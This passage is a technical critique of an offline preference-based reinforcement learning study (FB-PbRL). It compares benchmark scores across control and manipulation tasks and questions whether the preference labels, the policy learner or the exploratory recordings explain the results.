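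The walker scores seem oddly close. Five methods that use their labels in very different ways finished within 22 points of each other, and on each of the four walker tasks the best of the five beat the worst by no more than 11%. One explanation is that all five mostly reproduced the average recorded behaviour and the labels barely affected them. Training the same learners on a zero reward would be an easy way to test this, but Yang and colleagues report no such run, even though the survival instinct was their reason for changing benchmarks. The labels clearly mattered in the maze, where the same five methods' scores range from 16 to 338.

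The version of OPRL in this comparison also used three transformer reward models instead of the original seven plain networks, and it trained the policy with IQL instead of advantage-weighted regression. The low scores therefore apply to one implementation of the two-stage approach, and Yang and colleagues took most of its settings from code written for other benchmarks.

### Against methods that receive true rewards

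A second comparison tests FB-PbRL against zero-shot methods that compute their task vectors from 10,000 steps with true rewards. FB-PbRL used its smaller labelled dataset, which also covers 10,000 steps. The Laplacian method, the only one not in the first comparison, derives its features from a graph of the transitions between states.

| | Laplacian | HILP | FB | PSM | RLDP | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
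|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 317 | 194 | 386 | 626 | 610 | 645 |
| Walker | 137 | 348 | 720 | 689 | 622 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 601 | 290 | 562 | 619 | 613 | 826 |
| PointMass | 501 | 308 | 399 | 514 | 671 | 501 |
| All 16 tasks | 389 | 285 | 516 | 612 | 629 | 668 |

FB-PbRL has the best overall average and the best score on eight of the 16 tasks. Its average is 39 points higher than RLDP's, and all of that lead comes from the quadruped. Over the other three domains, RLDP averages 634 and FB-PbRL 615. RLDP is far ahead in the maze, at 671 to 501, and plain FB is ahead on the walker.

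FB-PbRL beat methods that see the true reward, but this doesn't show that preferences are the better source of information, because FB-PbRL fine-tuned its networks for a million steps on each task while the other methods kept theirs frozen. The frozen variant of FB-PbRL, with a larger set of labelled footage, scored 422, above HILP and the Laplacian method but well below FB, PSM and RLDP. Of the five comparison methods, Yang and colleagues ran only FB themselves and took the other four scores from an earlier study, so differences in code and settings may explain some of the smaller gaps.

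The choice of representation has a large effect on scores. Given the same true rewards, HILP averages 285 and RLDP averages 629. FB-PbRL builds on FB, which ranks third among the five, but Yang and colleagues' derivation would apply to any representation with a linear reward. A version built on RLDP might do better in the maze, but the study doesn't include one.

### Where the lead over earlier methods comes from

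FB-PbRL differs from the earlier preference methods in its pretraining, its policy learner and how it uses labels. FB-BT-FT, the variant that fine-tunes FB with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, helps to separate the effects of these differences. It uses labels much as OPRL does but has FB's networks, so its score shows how much of the gain is possible without the contrastive loss.

| | Best earlier method | FB with a Bradley–Terry reward | Full FB-PbRL | Share of the gain already present |
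|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 537 | 622 | 72% |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 601 | 763 | 68% |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 714 | 847 | 38% |

On the cheetah and the walker, about two thirds or more of the improvement comes with the FB backbone. The walker's share falls to 64% if we use the walker score of 794.5 that Yang and colleagues print beside FB-BT-FT. On the quadruped, most of the improvement comes later, because OPRL already scored well there and the new backbone had less room to improve the score.

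These shares contradict the simplest explanation for FB-PbRL's higher scores, that earlier methods did worse because they learned a reward model. With FB's networks, a reward model fitted to 2,000 comparisons more than doubled the best earlier walker score. The contrastive loss still adds a substantial 85 to 162 points in each domain, though the two methods also have different training schedules.

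However, the two backbones differ in several ways. The main layers of FB's forward network and policy are four times as wide as those of the IQL learner in OPRL, and FB trained for 3 million steps while IQL trained for at most 1 million. More training alone probably wouldn't have helped the older method, since Yang and colleagues saw no improvement in OPRL after 200,000 steps. The two also choose actions differently. IQL imitates recorded actions, while FB's policy isn't constrained to stay close to them.

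### Whether IQL suits exploratory data

That last difference may matter a great deal on these recordings. They come from ExORL, a collection of exploratory datasets that Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022). The researchers let nine exploration methods gather data without a task, added true rewards to the recorded steps afterwards, and trained policies with five algorithms. These were plain imitation; three offline algorithms, each with its own way of preventing the policy from relying on unfamiliar actions; and TD3, a standard algorithm for agents that practise, which has no such protection.

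TD3 generally beat all three offline algorithms on a pole-balancing cart, the cheetah and a robot arm. It also nearly solved both standing and walking when trained on a single walker dataset of a million steps. But the offline algorithms did better than TD3 when the data came from an agent trained on one task and the test used that same task. The best of them was TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3.

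The first section's example of an overrated, untried torque suggests why. Exploratory data probably contains a torque close to that one and shows its true value. The protection is then less necessary, and it has the drawback of tying the policy to the behaviour of an agent that wasn't trying to do anything in particular. Yarats and colleagues found that TD3 did nearly as well with a mixture containing only 25% exploratory data as with purely exploratory data, on tasks that the other recordings didn't show.

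The five algorithms tested did not include IQL, so the results are indirect evidence about OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE. Of the five, the closest to IQL is critic-regularised regression, which also imitates recorded actions selectively, and TD3 beat it.

IQL's value estimate is another reason for doubt. At the $\tau$ of 0.7 that Yang and colleagues used, a state with equal numbers of actions worth 40 and 60 has a value of 54. If only one action in ten is worth 60, as might happen when an agent explores aimlessly, the value falls to 44. IQL will then underrate every path that leads to this state, because the estimate mostly reflects the worse actions there. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 would increase the value to 58, but would also make the estimate more sensitive to errors in individual Q-values.

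IQL can work on this kind of data, though. With IQL, OPRL scored 918 on quadruped standing and 558 on the top-left room of the maze. The difficulty seems to depend on the task, and may be greatest for the walker, which has to balance while it moves.

Yang and colleagues don't report two runs that would settle most of this. The first is IQL trained with true rewards on the same recordings. If it also scored about 250 on the walker, preferences would have almost nothing to do with the earlier methods' low scores. The second is TD3 trained with OPRL's learned reward, which would show how much of the gain credited to FB's pretraining comes from using a less cautious policy learner.

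Yarats and colleagues recommend diverse recordings, while Li and colleagues warn that they can hurt performance. The findings are compatible because the first study used correct rewards and the second used wrong ones. Diverse data give the agent more ways to succeed but also more ways to survive without succeeding, so the result depends more on the reward. Exploratory data are therefore a good test of preference learning, but they are risky to use when labels are few or unreliable.

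### Scores with labels from people

In all 16 control tasks, a scripted teacher supplied the preference labels. For human labels, Yang and colleagues used existing datasets for two manipulation tasks. In Adroit Pen, a simulated hand must turn a pen to a target angle. This task has two sets of recordings, one from human demonstrations and one from a policy trained to imitate them. In the Meta-World task, a robot arm presses a button from above. OPRL and CLARIFY were left out because they need to select their own questions, and the questions in these datasets are already fixed.

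| Task | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human demonstrations | 70.2 ± 9.8 | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 4.5 ± 1.8 |
| Pen, imitation policy | 89.0 ± 10.1 | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 14.4 ± 8.2 |
| Button press | 71.2 ± 9.5 | 50.4 ± 9.6 | 70.0 ± 8.8 |

FB-PbRL clearly outperforms both LiRE and DPPO only on the second row. It matches LiRE on the button task and scores slightly below DPPO on the human demonstrations. It doesn't have the large lead here that it had on the control tasks, as one would expect if that lead came mostly from handling exploratory recordings well. The recordings here show people or programs attempting the task, so methods that stay close to the data can do well more easily.

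The button result also needs a control with uninformative rewards. Li and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning was robust to wrong rewards on a Meta-World button task. Their recordings differed from those used here, so the finding may not apply. If it does, the 200 human comparisons may have contributed less to the 71% success rate than they appear to.

The same question applies to the crowdsourced comparisons from the Uni-RLHF platform, the largest set of human labels in the field. With these labels, DTR outperformed IQL with a learned reward on hopper, walker and cheetah data. The improvement is useful, but Li and colleagues showed that several datasets of this type reward an agent merely for surviving, so the scores don't measure how much either method learned from the crowd's judgement.

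Better evidence for human labels comes from OPRL's pilot study with six volunteers. Policies trained on their labels scored about 120 in the medium-sized maze, compared with 31 to 35 for training with a constant or zero reward, 45 for a random policy and 135 for training with the true reward. The labels therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the difference between the random policy's score and the score with the true reward. The study covered only one easy task and a few people, but the recordings alone couldn't have produced a score of about 120.

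### Robustness to wrong labels

To test how human labeling mistakes would affect FB-PbRL, Yang and colleagues corrupted scripted labels. On the quadruped, its score declined gradually as noise increased, but at 20% noise it still beat all the earlier methods. On the walker, its score was stable up to 20% noise and then dropped noticeably.

The main text describes this noise as flipping each preference with the stated probability. The appendix describes a milder procedure, in which a corrupted preference becomes either its opposite or a tie, chosen at random, and a corrupted tie becomes a preference. If a reversal and a tie are equally likely, 20% noise reverses about 10% of the clear preferences and turns another 10% into ties.

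A rough estimate of the damage assumes that labeling mistakes are independent. The labels' average push in the right direction is then proportional to the share that are correct minus the share that are reversed. With 80% correct and 10% reversed, the push falls to 0.7 of its original strength, and the learner needs about twice as many labels to compensate ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$). If 20% were actually reversed, it would fall to 0.6, and the learner would need nearly three times as many. FB-PbRL had labels to spare, since cutting them from 2,000 to 200 in a separate quadruped test lowered its score by only about 10%. Its tolerance of 20% noise is therefore roughly what one would predict, but a method with 100 labels might not tolerate as much.

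The two algorithms in B-Pref's tests coped less well with mistakes in the labels than FB-PbRL did. They learn by practising, so an error in the reward can change what the agent experiences next and which clips people see. An offline learner's recordings stay the same however bad the labels are, which may partly explain FB-PbRL's steadier results.

Random labeling errors are the easiest kind to average out. If people consistently prefer the livelier of two clips, or can't see a large torque, their errors are systematic, and collecting more labels reinforces them. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher is closer to this kind of error than its teacher that makes random mistakes, but Yang and colleagues tested only random noise.

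### Labels that contradict the reward

The Pen labels are far noisier than any of these tests assumed. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the labels for the human demonstrations and 55% of those for the imitation policy contradicted the true reward. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on average. Each dataset has 100 pairs, and if none was labeled a tie, random guessing would get at least 55 wrong about 18% of the time and at least 60 wrong about 3% of the time. By this measure, the people labeling the pairs did no better than chance, and possibly worse.

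With 60% of the labels reversed, FB-PbRL still scored 70 and 89, and DPPO scored about 75 on both datasets. By the rough calculation above, that many reversed labels should lead the learner away from the true task.

People may have judged the clips by something sensible that the summed reward doesn't measure. Suppose one clip shows the pen on target for 60 steps before it slips away, and another shows 60 steps of fumbling followed by 40 steps on target. If each step on target earns 1, the first clip earns 60 and the second earns 40. Many people would still choose the second because it ends in success, and the regret model would often predict the same choice. A policy trained on such answers would learn to get the pen to its target and keep it there, so it would also earn a high true reward. Yang and colleagues describe the task's rewards as sparse, which adds to the problem because one of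 the two possible answers counts as a contradiction even when the clips earn almost the same.

The other possibility is that the methods learned the task mainly from the recordings rather than the preference labels. The recordings show people turning a pen, so imitating them is a good way to learn the task. Yang and colleagues added an imitation term to FB-PbRL for this task alone, and DPPO moves the policy towards preferred clips. If both clips in a pair show competent handling, it hardly matters which one is labelled as preferred.

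LiRE's scores of 4.5 and 14.4 are consistent with either explanation. LiRE fits a reward to the labels and then trains a policy on that reward, so chance-level labels would give the policy nothing useful to optimise. But a model that adds up rewards would also learn the wrong reward from people who were judging progress. Yang and colleagues offer a third explanation, that LiRE relies on the same clips recurring in many pairs, which doesn't happen in this dataset.

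The paper concludes that poor labels are the main limit on FB-PbRL's performance here, citing a quadruped test in which performance fell sharply for all the methods once noise approached 50%. But that test seems to be evidence against that conclusion. If the labels were corrupted as the appendix describes, 50% noise would still leave about twice as many correct preferences as reversed ones, which is much better than the Pen labels. Yet the quadruped's score fell while the Pen score stayed high. The most obvious difference is that the quadruped's recordings came from aimless exploration and the Pen recordings came from demonstrations, so the recordings probably account for most of the Pen result.

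The test that Li and colleagues recommend for rewards could be applied to preference labels to settle whether the 100 comparisons matter. It would train FB-PbRL on the Pen data once with every label reversed, once with the labels shuffled, and once with imitation alone. If the scores stay between 70 and 89, the comparisons contributed almost nothing. If reversing the labels ruins the policy, the labelers conveyed useful information that the benchmark's reward fails to capture.
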